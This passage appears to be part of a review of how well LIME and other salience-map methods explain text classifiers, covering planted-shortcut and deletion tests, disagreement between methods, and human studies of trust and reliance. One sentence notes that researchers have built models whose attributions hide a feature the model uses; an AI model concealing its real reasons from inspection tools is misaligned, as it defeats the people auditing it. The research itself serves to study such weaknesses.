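Researchers who plant a shortcut know what to look for, but users usually don't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using only images, which were hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They trained some networks to depend on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and compared them with normal networks. They tested integrated gradients and three other gradient methods, but not LIME.

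When the image contained the tag, the maps for networks that used the tag highlighted it fairly well. Their similarity to an ideal map ranged from 0.47 to 0.88, where 1 means identical. All the methods did poorly on the blurred background.

The maps also highlighted the tag when the network ignored it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient's map had a similarity of 0.76 to the ideal map for a tag-using network when the network was normal, but only 0.71 when the network used the tag. A user who saw the tag highlighted could not have concluded much about whether the network used it.

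When the image contained no tag, the maps gave no clear warning. For three of the four methods, the maps from the two types of network differed, with a similarity of only about 0.3 to 0.4. But nothing in the difference indicated a tag, and a user rarely has a sound version of the same network for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) makes a similar comparison of networks with and without shortcuts, but argues that some post-hoc explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts.

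Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend a dog classifier. For classifiers that used a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with salience maps, whether or not participants had been warned about shortcuts. The maps seem to have made people somewhat more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier.

Unsuspected shortcuts may be easier to notice in text than in images, because a highlighted word is easier to recognise than a slight blur. "Posting" in the newsgroups data, for example, was common and obviously out of place. But users can miss a rarer word. If none of the reviews that the bookseller's manager reads contains "Kindle", the word can't appear in their explanations. Adebayo and colleagues advise users who want to confirm a shortcut to explain inputs that contain it, but users can do this only for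 shortcuts they already suspect.

### Deletion tests

A planted shortcut shows how a method performs on a specially trained model. To test the scores for a finished model, researchers usually delete words and see how the prediction changes. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets for evaluating explanations, define two measures:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

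sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Here x is the text, r is the set of highlighted words, and m is the probability that the model gives to the label it originally predicted. High comprehensiveness is good because it means that the prediction depended on the highlighted words. Despite the name, low sufficiency is also good, because those words alone produce nearly the same prediction.

Suppose a classifier gives "A dull book about whales" a 0.90 probability of being negative. The probability is 0.30 without "dull" and 0.85 with "dull" alone, so an explanation that highlights "dull" has a comprehensiveness of 0.60 and a sufficiency of 0.05, both good. The probability is 0.88 without "whales" and 0.40 with "whales" alone, so an explanation that highlights "whales" has a comprehensiveness of 0.02 and a sufficiency of 0.50, both bad.

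The two measures can also disagree. Suppose "A dull, tedious book about whales" gets 0.92, and deleting "dull" lowers this to 0.89 because "tedious" is still there. Highlighting "dull" alone has a comprehensiveness of only 0.03, although its sufficiency is 0.07, which is good. Zhou and colleagues object to deletion tests because of this saturation problem. Highlighting both words would solve it here, but a method that ranks "tedious" low will still get a poor result.

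LIME and gradient methods score every word, so DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the results. LIME had the best comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets and the best sufficiency on six. On film reviews, its comprehensiveness was 0.19, compared with 0.14 for gradients, 0.13 for attention and 0.06 for random scores. On e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the lead was larger, with LIME at 0.44 and gradients at 0.18.

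On the film reviews, attention matched the passages marked by human annotators more closely than LIME did, even though deleting LIME's words changed the predictions more. LIME's explanations were therefore less plausible but more faithful to the model, if the deletion test measures faithfulness. Researchers have also built models whose attributions hide a feature that the models use.

Gradient-based methods do better in other comparisons. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020) compared several groups of methods on three tasks and three types of network. According to the thesis *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022), the study's main finding was that gradient-based methods performed best across tasks and network types. Besides faithfulness, the study assessed several other properties, including how well the scores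 indicate the model's confidence and how far they agree with human annotations.

These results probably conflict partly because the tests differ. LIME's scores and ERASER's measures both come from deleting words, so ERASER somewhat favours LIME. Bastings and colleagues instead tested whether planted tokens ranked highest, and the gradient norm did better than LIME on BERT. Their test is stronger evidence about faithfulness because the correct answer doesn't depend on deleting words. But it covers only simple rules, while ERASER covers whatever the models learned from real data.

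Deletion also produces unnatural text, so both measures partly reflect how the model reacts to fragments. This is a particular problem for sufficiency, which runs the model on only the highlighted words. On MultiRC, a set of questions about short passages, LIME's average sufficiency was −0.08, meaning the model was more confident given the fragments than given the full text. Lower scores count as better, but this one might well be a sign that the model handles fragments badly. DeYoung and colleagues say that how to measure faithfulness is an open question.

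Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, found that the tests also failed to detect a skewed method when the model had no strong reason for its prediction. They trained networks on texts with random labels, which gave the networks nothing useful to learn. Both measures were close to zero for all six methods, even though the plain gradient strongly favoured certain positions in the text.

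Deletion tests also give mixed results on whether LIME works better for larger models. A 2024 study by Heyen and others, cited by Kamp and colleagues, ran LIME on four sizes of the same language model, from 22 to 304 million parameters. The explanations became more faithful as the model grew, but comprehensiveness did not agree with the other measures of faithfulness.

### Agreement and disagreement between methods

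Users who can't run any of these tests often compare several salience maps instead, but the maps can disagree. Bastings and colleagues give an example from a BERT classifier and a sentence that mentions Eastwood. The token "eastwood" has the highest score in the sentence from the gradient norm, the lowest from LIME and gradient times input, and a middling one from integrated gradients. A developer who suspected that the classifier associated certain names with a label would not know whether the maps supported her suspicion.

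Researchers call this the disagreement problem, and Kamp and colleagues cite Krishna and others (2022) among the studies that found it. But methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. If "eastwood" pushed strongly against the predicted label, LIME and gradient times input would correctly give it very negative scores, and gradient norm, which is unsigned, would correctly give it a high one. The middling score from integrated gradients is harder to reconcile with the others, though the method's baseline may explain the difference.

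Agreement between methods can be just as misleading. When Bastings and colleagues used a baseline of zeros for BERT, integrated gradients and gradient times input had the same precision, to two decimal places, in all nine tests. On SST2's single-token shortcut, both had a precision of 0.29, so a user who took one as confirmation of the other would have been falsely reassured.

Methods can also share a preference for certain words or places in the text. Kamp and colleagues tested for such preferences using BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 successor. They gave random labels to artificial texts of 20 tokens, some of which were random strings of full stops and commas. Because neither the position nor the type of a token predicted the label, a method without preferences should give its top score to each position about equally often. They measured the distance from this even pattern on a scale from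 0 to 1.

For BERT, the distance was between 0.39 and 0.53 for the plain gradient, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 for LIME and 0.11 to 0.23 for integrated gradients. Explanations for ModernBERT, a newer model, had less position bias than those for BERT on two of the three datasets and tied on the third, but they had more lexical bias (a preference for certain tokens) on all three.

In all six combinations of model and dataset, the method whose choice of positions differed most from the others' was also the furthest from the even pattern. Kamp and colleagues cautiously take this as evidence that an outlying explanation is more likely to be unreliable. However, the result is partly guaranteed, because if most methods are close to the even pattern, any method far from it must also be far from those methods. It also does not show that the majority is right when the true pattern is unknown.

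The bias may come from the network itself. A network trained on random labels still produces an output, and that output might really depend most on the first token, in which case the gradient would reflect the network accurately. Kamp and colleagues point out that the methods have different preferences on the same network, so the network can't be the only source. This is a fair argument, but it doesn't settle which preferences are errors, because the methods measure different things.

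In a more realistic test, Kamp and colleagues trained the networks to recognise whether a text describes causes and effects. They took groups of three sentences and put each group in all six possible orders. If one sentence contains the strongest clue, it should get the top score wherever it appears, so the top scores should be spread evenly over the three positions. The networks classified the texts almost perfectly, and the position biases were mostly small. BERT's explanations leaned slightly towards the last sentence, especially for texts with no causal relation. LIME gave the most consistent results when they retrained the networks from different random starting points.

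This may explain why the plain gradient was so skewed on the random texts even though its norm was so accurate on BERT in the planted-shortcut test. The planted tokens strongly influenced the network's prediction, and the gradient norm identified them. No token in the random texts had such an influence, but some token always has the highest score. A salience map looks much the same in both cases, so the user can't tell them apart by its colours.

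The bookseller's practitioner can adapt the reordering test to her own reviews. She might move the sentence containing "dull" from the end of a review to the beginning and compare the two maps. If "dull" drops from first place to tenth, she should check whether the classifier's probability has also changed before concluding that the method is at fault. A large change would mean that the classifier itself is sensitive to sentence order. If the probability stays the same, the method is more likely to be at fault, but she should still delete "dull" from both versions to see whether its effect on the probability has changed.

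## Studies of whether people understand and correct models better with explanations

An explanation's scores can match what the model used and still not help someone who misreads them or can't act on them. Researchers have studied this by giving people explanations and asking them to choose between classifiers, repair one, or predict or change its output. People did well at choosing and repairing, but much worse at predicting.

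### Choosing and repairing a classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues ran two experiments with the newsgroup classifiers that separate atheism from Christianity. The original classifier was more accurate on held-out posts, but the cleaned version did better on web pages. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning.

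In the first experiment, each participant read six posts, with the two classifiers' six-word explanations side by side, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. There were four versions, with 100 participants each. The explanations came from either LIME or the simpler deletion method, and the posts came from either submodular pick or a random draw. In every version, participants were good at finding the better classifier. They did better with LIME than with the deletion method, and much better with submodular pick than with random posts.

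The explanations were useful, because anyone who relied on held-out accuracy would have chosen the wrong classifier. It is harder to say how much they added, because no group chose between the classifiers using only the posts and predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the newsgroups data without noticing its serious problems, which suggests that such a group would have struggled.

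The choice was also fairly easy because the researchers had made the better classifier by removing words that would not generalise, so participants mostly had to notice which classifier still used them. They needed to see only a few of these words in the explanations, which may be why they did well even with the deletion method. The bookseller's manager would find it harder to choose between two classifiers that each used a different shortcut.

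In the second experiment, participants tried to repair the worse classifier. Each saw ten posts with ten highlighted words per post and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The researchers then retrained it without those words. Ten people took part in the first round, which produced ten new classifiers. Five more people worked on each of those, which produced 50, and a third round brought the number to 250. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so three people working in turn could repair a classifier in about 11 minutes.

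Accuracy on the web pages, which the participants never saw, improved over the rounds, and improved more with submodular pick than with random posts. Participants also largely agreed on which words to remove. With submodular pick, they removed an average of 200 words, and 174 words were each removed by at least half of the participants.

This experiment gives stronger evidence than the first, because it measured the accuracy of a working classifier on new data. It shows that lay people can repair a classifier with LIME's help, at least when they know which words are relevant to the subject. But there was again no group without explanations, and people might have done as well with a plain list of the words that occurred much more often in one class than in the other. "Posting" would have been near the top of that list.

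### Huskies, wolves and snow

The best-known of the three experiments with people in the LIME paper used photographs instead of text. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On new pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes a study in which 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten predictions from a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. The classifier was wrong about two of the animals, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and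 answered the questions again.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The fall in trust was appropriate, but it may not have come from good judgement. The students judged only one classifier, a bad one, so someone who became more suspicious of any classifier after seeing an explanation would have given the same answers as someone who understood the problem. The researchers needed to test a good classifier as well to tell the two apart. If the number of students who trusted that one had also fallen from 10 to 3, the explanations would merely have made people wary. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues require this comparison to show that trust is warranted.

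The study also had no control group. Students might have lost some trust in the model just from looking at the two mistakes again and answering the same questions a second time, without any explanation. The answers about snow are more convincing evidence that the explanations had an effect, because general suspicion would not lead people to name snow. A second look at the pictures might have led some students to name it, but probably not 13 more.

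### Predicting the model's output

Simulatability tests avoid some of these problems because participants predict the model's output instead of giving an opinion about it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran two such tests with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new examples. They then studied the same 16 with explanations and predicted the outputs for the new examples again. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an example, the model's output and an altered version of the example, and predicted the output for the altered version. They made this prediction once without an explanation of the original output and once with it.

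Participants never saw an explanation of the example for which they had to predict the model's output, because LIME's display includes the predicted probability, which would have given away the answer. The model was wrong on half the examples, so a participant who always gave the true label would have predicted the model's output correctly only half the time.

Hase and Bansal used sentences from film reviews, which a neural network labelled positive or negative. They also used tabular census data, from which another network predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

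| Data | Average accuracy before explanations | Change with LIME | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 62.7% | +1.0 points | −8.6 to +10.6 |
| Census records | 70.7% | +11.3 points | +2.4 to +20.1 |

Hase and Bansal tested whether five explanation methods helped people predict a model's output on census records and on text. Of the ten combinations, only LIME on census records produced a statistically significant gain. That result is uncertain, because if none of the methods worked, there would still be roughly a 13% chance that at least one of ten independent tests gave a result this strong. LIME showed no clear benefit on text, but the interval for its effect there is wide, so it may still have a useful effect that the study was too small to detect.

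If the difference between text and tables is real, it is probably because what participants learn from one table record is easier to apply to another. Every census record has the same columns, so a participant who learns that the model favours people with more education can use this on the next record, whereas a film review mostly contains words that were not in the 16 examples. Participants also said they found it hard to remember what they had learned.

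Another difficulty is that LIME only removes words, so its explanations give no information about words added to a text. In one item from the counterfactual test, the network labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive and the altered version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", negative. LIME's explanation of the original gave a constant of 0.91 and scores smaller than 0.04 for five words, which suggested that the label would stay positive whatever happened to those words. It couldn't account for "devoid", which wasn't in the original. Across all the explanation methods, only 7 of 13 responses to this item were correct.

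Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. On text, LIME had the highest average rating of the five methods, 4.8 out of 7, even though it hardly changed people's accuracy. Across all methods, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted better after explanations they rated highly. A developer who asks users whether they like an explanation may therefore learn little about whether it helps them.

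### Editing reviews to change the output

Predicting a model's output may be too hard a test of understanding, because a person might learn a few of the model's associations without knowing how they combine into a prediction. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) therefore also asked people to edit texts to change the model's prediction.

The study's classifiers separated genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People classify only about 60% of these reviews correctly, while a BERT classifier got 89.8% right. Participants therefore had few useful ideas of their own about which words mattered, and any improvement would have to come from what they learned about the classifier.

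Each participant first guessed the classifier's label for a review, then had three minutes to edit the review and lower the classifier's confidence in that label. The classifier's output updated as they typed. They could rephrase the review, such as by changing "My husband and I" to "We", but could not change the experience it described, such as by inventing a rude receptionist. After every two practice reviews with highlighted words, they worked on a test review without highlights. The study had 173 participants, about 25 in each group.

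The table gives the results for BERT.

| Explanation during practice | Labels changed in practice | Labels changed in test | Average fall in confidence in test | Labels guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 12.4% | 9.2 points | 57.1% |
| LIME | 14.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points | 56.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 23.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points | 56.6% |
| Coefficients of a linear imitation | 32.2% | 21.3% | 14.9 points | 60.5% |
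| The same coefficients and global word lists | 40.6% | 31.6% | 23.6 points | 55.7% |

LIME didn't help people change the label, even while the highlights were on the screen. Its lower figures in the test could easily be due to chance. Integrated gradients helped during practice, but the benefit disappeared when the highlights were removed.

The most successful explanation came from a linear model that Arora and colleagues trained to imitate BERT on about 13,700 other hotel reviews. It gave the same label as BERT for 88.2% of them. Like LIME's surrogate, it assigned a coefficient to each word, but it was global, describing BERT's behaviour across many reviews instead of around one. One group saw highlights based on these coefficients. Another group also saw the 20 words most strongly associated with each label, and did clearly better than the group without explanations in both practice and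 the test. Highlights alone led to a smaller and less certain gain in the test.

The lists probably helped because they included words that were not in the review. A salience map can suggest which words to remove but not which to add. Among participants who had seen the lists, about 18% of insertions in the test contained a listed word. The same 40 words were also relevant to every review, so they were worth remembering, whereas a local explanation might not apply to the next text.

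Participants followed LIME's highlights. The first word they replaced in a review was among the top 20% of words by LIME score 67% of the time, a larger share than for any other method. But the highlights didn't help them much, since editing words that LIME highlighted lowered the classifier's confidence less than editing words highlighted by integrated gradients or the linear imitation.

No explanation clearly improved people's guesses about the label, not even highlights that showed the actual coefficients of a separate linear classifier and so were faithful by construction. Participants who saw these highlights guessed 54.5% of the classifier's labels correctly, compared with 53.1% for those who didn't. Knowing which words to change is evidently easier than adding up the effects of all the words in a review. End users also need to know when a label is wrong, which is a different skill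 from being able to change it.

### How accurate an explanation has to be

LIME's results on text may be weak because its scores are inaccurate or because people can't use accurate scores. Comparing real methods doesn't separate these causes well, because their displays also differ in appearance and complexity. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, instead varied the accuracy of the explanation and kept its appearance the same.

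The experiment used artificial time series, not text. Each was a wiggly line with a peak or a valley added in one short section. A simulated AI labelled the line A if the added shape was a peak and B if it was a valley. The rest of the line had peaks and valleys of a similar size, so participants needed a coloured band to show them where to look. The band covered the right section completely in one group, and overlapped it by 85%, 70% or 55% in the others. The 200 participants each made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without.

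Participants correctly predicted 69.0% of the labels in the second set with full overlap, 62.5% with 85% overlap, 54.4% with 70% and 52.5% with 55%. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than with full overlap, but the difference between 85% and full overlap was inconclusive. Accuracy differed little between 70% and 55%, perhaps because it was already close to the guessing rate at 70%.

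Accuracy matters, but even with a perfect explanation (full overlap), only 23 of 51 participants got at least 80% right, and many of the others stayed near chance. Of those 23, only 12 could correctly describe the pattern the AI used. The other 11 may have learned a useful habit without understanding it, or may have found the pattern hard to put into words.

Participants' ratings of their own understanding were related to their accuracy only when the explanation was fully correct. With 55% overlap, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% at full overlap.

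The percentages don't apply directly to text. A slightly misplaced band may still cover part of the peak, but a salience map that highlights the word next to "Kindle" misses the shortcut altogether. Readers of a review also know what the words mean, which could help them make sense of a poor explanation or lead them to believe it. Every group in Baer and colleagues' study saw a coloured band, so the results don't show whether an inaccurate explanation is worse than none.

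### Misreading the colours

Explanations that colour the words of a text have an added problem, because people see the words as well as the colours. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether people read the colours as intended. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short review sentences with randomly coloured words and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. If people went by colour alone, properties of the word such as its length would not affect their ratings.

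Colour had by far the strongest effect, so people were mostly reading the map correctly. But other things also affected their ratings:

- Longer words seemed more important, up to about eight letters, probably because they have a larger coloured area.
- Words in longer sentences seemed less important.
- Strongly positive or negative words seemed more important than neutral ones.
- A word's rating depended on how its colour compared with the others in the sentence.
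- Ratings rose over the course of the session.

The effect of positive and negative words suggests that people's ratings partly reflected which words they would have relied on themselves. One participant gave a full stop only 3 out of 7, despite its red colour, because they couldn't see why it would matter. This tendency is a problem for anyone looking for shortcuts, which are often words that a reader would not expect to matter. Even if a faithful map coloured "Kindle" deep red, the bookseller's employee might underrate it because the word is neutral.

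Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task. Word length, sentence length and presentation order mattered again, and so did capitalisation, grammatical role and position in the sentence. In a third study, they replaced the random colours with integrated gradients scores calculated with LIT. Word length still had an effect, but the strength of a word's sentiment no longer had a significant effect. That study had fewer ratings of ordinary colour maps, about 3,000 against 7,500 in the first, so it could have missed a small effect. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) confirmed the effects of word length, presentation order, capitalisation and grammatical role on Wikipedia texts, with both random scores and SHAP.

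Schuff and colleagues also tried two corrections. Replacing the colours with bar charts removed the effect of word length. Adjusting the colours to compensate for the ratings people were likely to give reduced the drift over the session. Both are useful, and the bar chart is easy to adopt, but they correct only how people see the display. A reader who thinks a full stop can't matter may still think so when it has a tall bar.

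### How practitioners use the tools

Practitioners should be better than lay people at interpreting scores, and they can check the model and data for themselves. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied whether they do in *Interpreting Interpretability*, using data and tools from outside natural language processing. Each participant worked with census records and used either the SHAP package or InterpretML, a package for models simple enough to read directly from charts.

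The researchers first interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then planted such problems in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as if someone had filled in missing values carelessly. The model's predictions then jumped at age 38. Eleven employees of a large technology company explored the data, the model and the charts, and answered questions designed to lead them to the problems.

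Participants got credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, but on average they identified only 2.5 of the six issues. Four of the eleven noticed the problem with age, and one noticed that the same type of employer appeared under three names. They were still confident that they understood the charts, giving themselves an average of 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the jump at 38, admitted not knowing why it was there, and decided that it "makes sense". Others trusted a tool because it was public and popular. Two participants, however, made little use of the tools because the charts didn't explain enough.

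Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 data scientists. About half saw the normal charts, and the others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. This second group was less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less willing to deploy it. Few people in either group said they were suspicious. Across the whole survey, about two thirds rated the model as ready for use.

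The written answers suggest why. One participant used the rearranged charts to tell a story about a married, college-educated person with a full-time job, and concluded that the high predicted income made sense. The story was plausible because the participant already knew what high earners tend to be like. PAIR's explanation of why "often" changed the sign of a LIME score has the same weakness.

Neither part of the 2020 study had a group without tools, so the participants might have missed just as many problems without them. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) made that comparison with 119 practitioners. Those with access to interpretability tools spent about a fifth as much time on the task and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. The researchers attribute this to bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle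 for an answer that seems good enough.

The eleven data scientists in the 2020 study had the data and the model open in the same notebook, so they could have used the charts as a source of hypotheses to test, which is how PAIR recommends using salience maps. Counting the people aged 38 would have shown the problem, but most of the data scientists didn't suspect one.

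## Experiments on whether explanations help people rely on the right predictions

Deciding whether to accept a classifier's label for each text is a different task from spotting a bad classifier. In the main experiments on this decision, explanations mostly made people more willing to accept predictions and did little to help them tell correct ones from incorrect ones.

### Why higher trust or accuracy is not enough

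Suppose the bookseller's employee checks 100 labels, of which 80 are right. There are only two possible labels, so when she rejects a wrong one, she chooses the right one. The table shows invented results for her work with and without explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 70 of 80 (87.5%) | 78 of 80 (97.5%) |
| Wrong labels accepted | 10 of 20 (50%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
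| Errors caught | 10 | 4 |
| Final accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Gap between the two acceptance rates | 37.5 points | 17.5 points |

With explanations, she accepts 94 labels instead of 80, so her trust would probably score higher on a questionnaire. Her accuracy has also risen. But she now misses 16 of the classifier's 20 errors, and whether she accepts a label depends much less on whether it is right.

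Her accuracy improves only because she accepts more labels, both right and wrong, and right labels are four times as common. If the classifier were right on 50 of the 100 reviews and she accepted the same percentages of right and wrong labels as in the table, explanations would lower her accuracy from about 69% to 59%.

Whether explanations help her also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the table, explanations lead her to reject eight fewer right labels but miss six more errors. If missing an error does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as rejecting a right label, she is worse off with explanations, even though her accuracy is higher.

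The gap can shrink even if she is just as good at telling right labels from wrong ones. Acceptance can't go above 100%, so the gap tends to narrow when someone becomes readier to accept labels in general. Psychologists separate this readiness from the ability to tell labels apart with d′, the difference between the two acceptance rates after each is converted to a position on the normal curve. Here d′ is 1.15 without explanations and 1.12 with them, so her ability has hardly changed, although local explanations are supposed to improve it.

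### Deceptive hotel reviews

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and Mechanical Turk workers had written the fakes. A linear classifier labelled 87% of the held-out reviews correctly. Each version of the experiment had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each and earned a bonus for every correct answer.

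Some participants saw the ten words in the review with the largest coefficients, highlighted either in one colour or in shades of blue. The highlights came from the classifier's coefficients, not from LIME, so their faithfulness was not in doubt. The highlights didn't show which label a word supported, because that would have revealed the prediction.

Highlights without a label improved accuracy only slightly. Showing the label raised accuracy by about 21% relative to people working alone, and adding a statement that the classifier was about 87% accurate brought the gain to about 46%. Adding highlights to the label instead of this statement had a similar effect.

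*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists accuracies of 51.1% for people alone, 74.6% for people with the classifier's help and 87.0% for the classifier alone. A person with no insight into the reviews could score about 74.6% by following a random 83% of the classifier's labels and reversing the rest, or 87% by following every label.

Lai and Tan found that participants followed right labels more often than wrong ones, so they could tell them apart to some extent. But participants were also more likely to follow a label when it came with an accuracy statement, even if the stated accuracy was poor. If highlights have a similar effect, they may also work by making the label seem more authoritative.

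This experiment measured reliance, since its results come from what people chose. Lai and Tan wanted a person to make the final decision for ethical and legal reasons, arguing, for example, that a government should not have the authority to block information automatically. That is a good reason to accept some loss of accuracy, but a weaker one if the person can't tell which labels to overrule, because her approval then offers little protection against the machine's mistakes.

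### Sentiment and law-exam questions

Bansal and colleagues found the same problem in eight earlier sets of results, on tasks from predicting income to spotting the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery. Explanations had improved people's decisions, but the AI alone did better than people using it. On the income task, people scored 65% alone and 73% with the AI, while the AI alone scored 75%. In such a study, anything that makes people follow the AI more often will look helpful.

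The researchers, who included Ribeiro, one of LIME's inventors, chose tasks and examples on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that neither accepting all of the AI's predictions nor ignoring them would give the best result.

| Task | Items per person | AI's accuracy | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of beer reviews | 50 | 84% | Words highlighted by LIME, or phrases chosen by a researcher |
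| Sentiment of book reviews | 50 | 84% | Words highlighted by LIME, or phrases chosen by a researcher |
| Law-school admission questions | 20 | 65% | Short written arguments, prepared by a researcher |

The team recruited 1,626 people and analysed data from about 100 for each version of each task. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. The confidence was a percentage that the researchers had adjusted to match how often the sentiment classifier was right. Participants learned after each item whether they were right, and earned a small bonus for every correct answer. On the reviews, they earned an extra bonus if their accuracy exceeded 90%, which they could not reach by following the AI every time because it was right on only 84% of them.

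LIME's highlights came in three forms. One showed only the words that supported the predicted label, and another showed the words for both labels in different colours. The third, adaptive form showed both sets of words if the classifier's confidence was below about 89% and only the words for the predicted label otherwise. The team added the researcher's phrases to see whether better explanations than LIME's would help more. They used written arguments for the law questions because they found no automated method that gave reasonable explanations.

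On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when LIME also highlighted the words supporting the predicted label. Adding LIME probably changed the score on these reviews by between −2.5 and +0.5 points, based on the published averages and spreads, which is good evidence against a large benefit. No form of explanation, including the adaptive highlights and the researcher's phrases, was significantly better than the AI's answer and confidence alone on any task.

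Two effects largely cancelled out in the average. On beer reviews and law questions, explaining only the predicted answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as in the invented example. On book reviews, however, it improved accuracy by 5% over showing only the AI's confidence when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews obvious and may have learned to rely on it less. In a sample of written comments, 30% of participants on book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% on law questions.

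Confidence was hard to improve on because it already identified nearly all the errors. In each set of reviews, the 25 predictions with the lowest confidence included seven of the AI's eight mistakes. A person who read those 25 reviews carefully and accepted the AI's predictions for the other 25 would have accepted only one error. Explanations could have helped by exposing that error or by helping people judge the low-confidence reviews correctly, but they did neither often enough to raise average accuracy.

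The experiment is also limited because it included only eight errors. Each group had a hundred people, but everyone judged the same reviews, so a few unusual mistakes could have shaped the results for wrong predictions. This may partly explain the difference between the book and beer reviews.

On beer reviews, 70% of participants found the AI's help useful when it came with the researcher's phrases, compared with 57% when it came with confidence alone, even though accuracy was no better. When participants described how they had used the AI, 138 mentioned using the explanation, but only 17 said they used it to check the AI's reasoning. Another 29 said they used it to skim the text.

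The comparison with confidence matters for LIME's standard display because the display shows class probabilities next to the coloured words. If it helps someone decide which labels to accept, the probabilities may be the reason, rather than the coloured words. A trial that compared the full display with a bare label could not separate their effects.

### When an explanation lets people check the answer

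Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, give evidence that explanations can help. Participants looked for the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. Across five experiments with 731 people, over-reliance depended on the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake.

They argue that people decide, roughly, whether checking the AI is worth the effort. If the maze is easy, an explanation saves little work because a person can solve it unaided. If the maze is hard and the explanation is easy to follow, checking takes much less effort than solving, so people are more likely to check. If the explanation is as hard to follow as the maze, they have little reason to check.

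Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps a person decide only to the extent that it lets her verify the AI's answer. An accurate and easily understood account of how the model reasoned may not let her do that. They also think that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed that the employee could make good decisions by comparing the model's reasons with what she knows about good reasons. In Fok and Weld's account, she instead uses the explanation to check whether the label is right, and it doesn't matter much whether the model used the same evidence. The two approaches give different results for the review "I expected a dull waste of an evening and could not put it down", where the model's reasons look good but only reading to the end shows that the label is wrong.

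Sentiment and deception are useful tests of the verification argument because they differ in what the reader can judge. Almost anyone can read a short beer review and tell whether the writer liked the beer. Participants in the study by Bansal and colleagues needed about 17 seconds per review, so LIME could save them very little work. To check the label, they had to read the text, just as they would to do the task without help.

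Highlights can make checking less thorough. Bansal and colleagues show a book review that the AI wrongly labelled positive, with a favourable sentence early on but not at the end. If only the favourable sentence is highlighted, a reader can easily stop there. Highlighting the evidence for both labels draws attention to the ending. In the researchers' pilot study, people who saw both kinds of evidence highlighted relied less on wrong labels, but they also did less well when the AI was right.

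People judge whether hotel reviews are deceptive little better than chance, so reading the text doesn't settle the question. Lai and Tan mention that fake reviews tend to contain less sensory language and less detail about the layout of a place. A highlighted word might alert a reader to such a pattern, but it doesn't let her confirm that the writer stayed at the hotel. The classifier's coefficients were the true reasons for its labels, but they couldn't show whether a label was correct.

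Both results fit the argument because readers can verify a beer review's label without the highlights, but can't verify a hotel review's label even with them.

The written arguments didn't improve accuracy on the law-exam questions, even though people could check them and each question took about a minute, leaving some effort to save. This may be because the researcher wrote a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones, in the same style. Checking whether an argument was sound may then have taken as long as answering the question.

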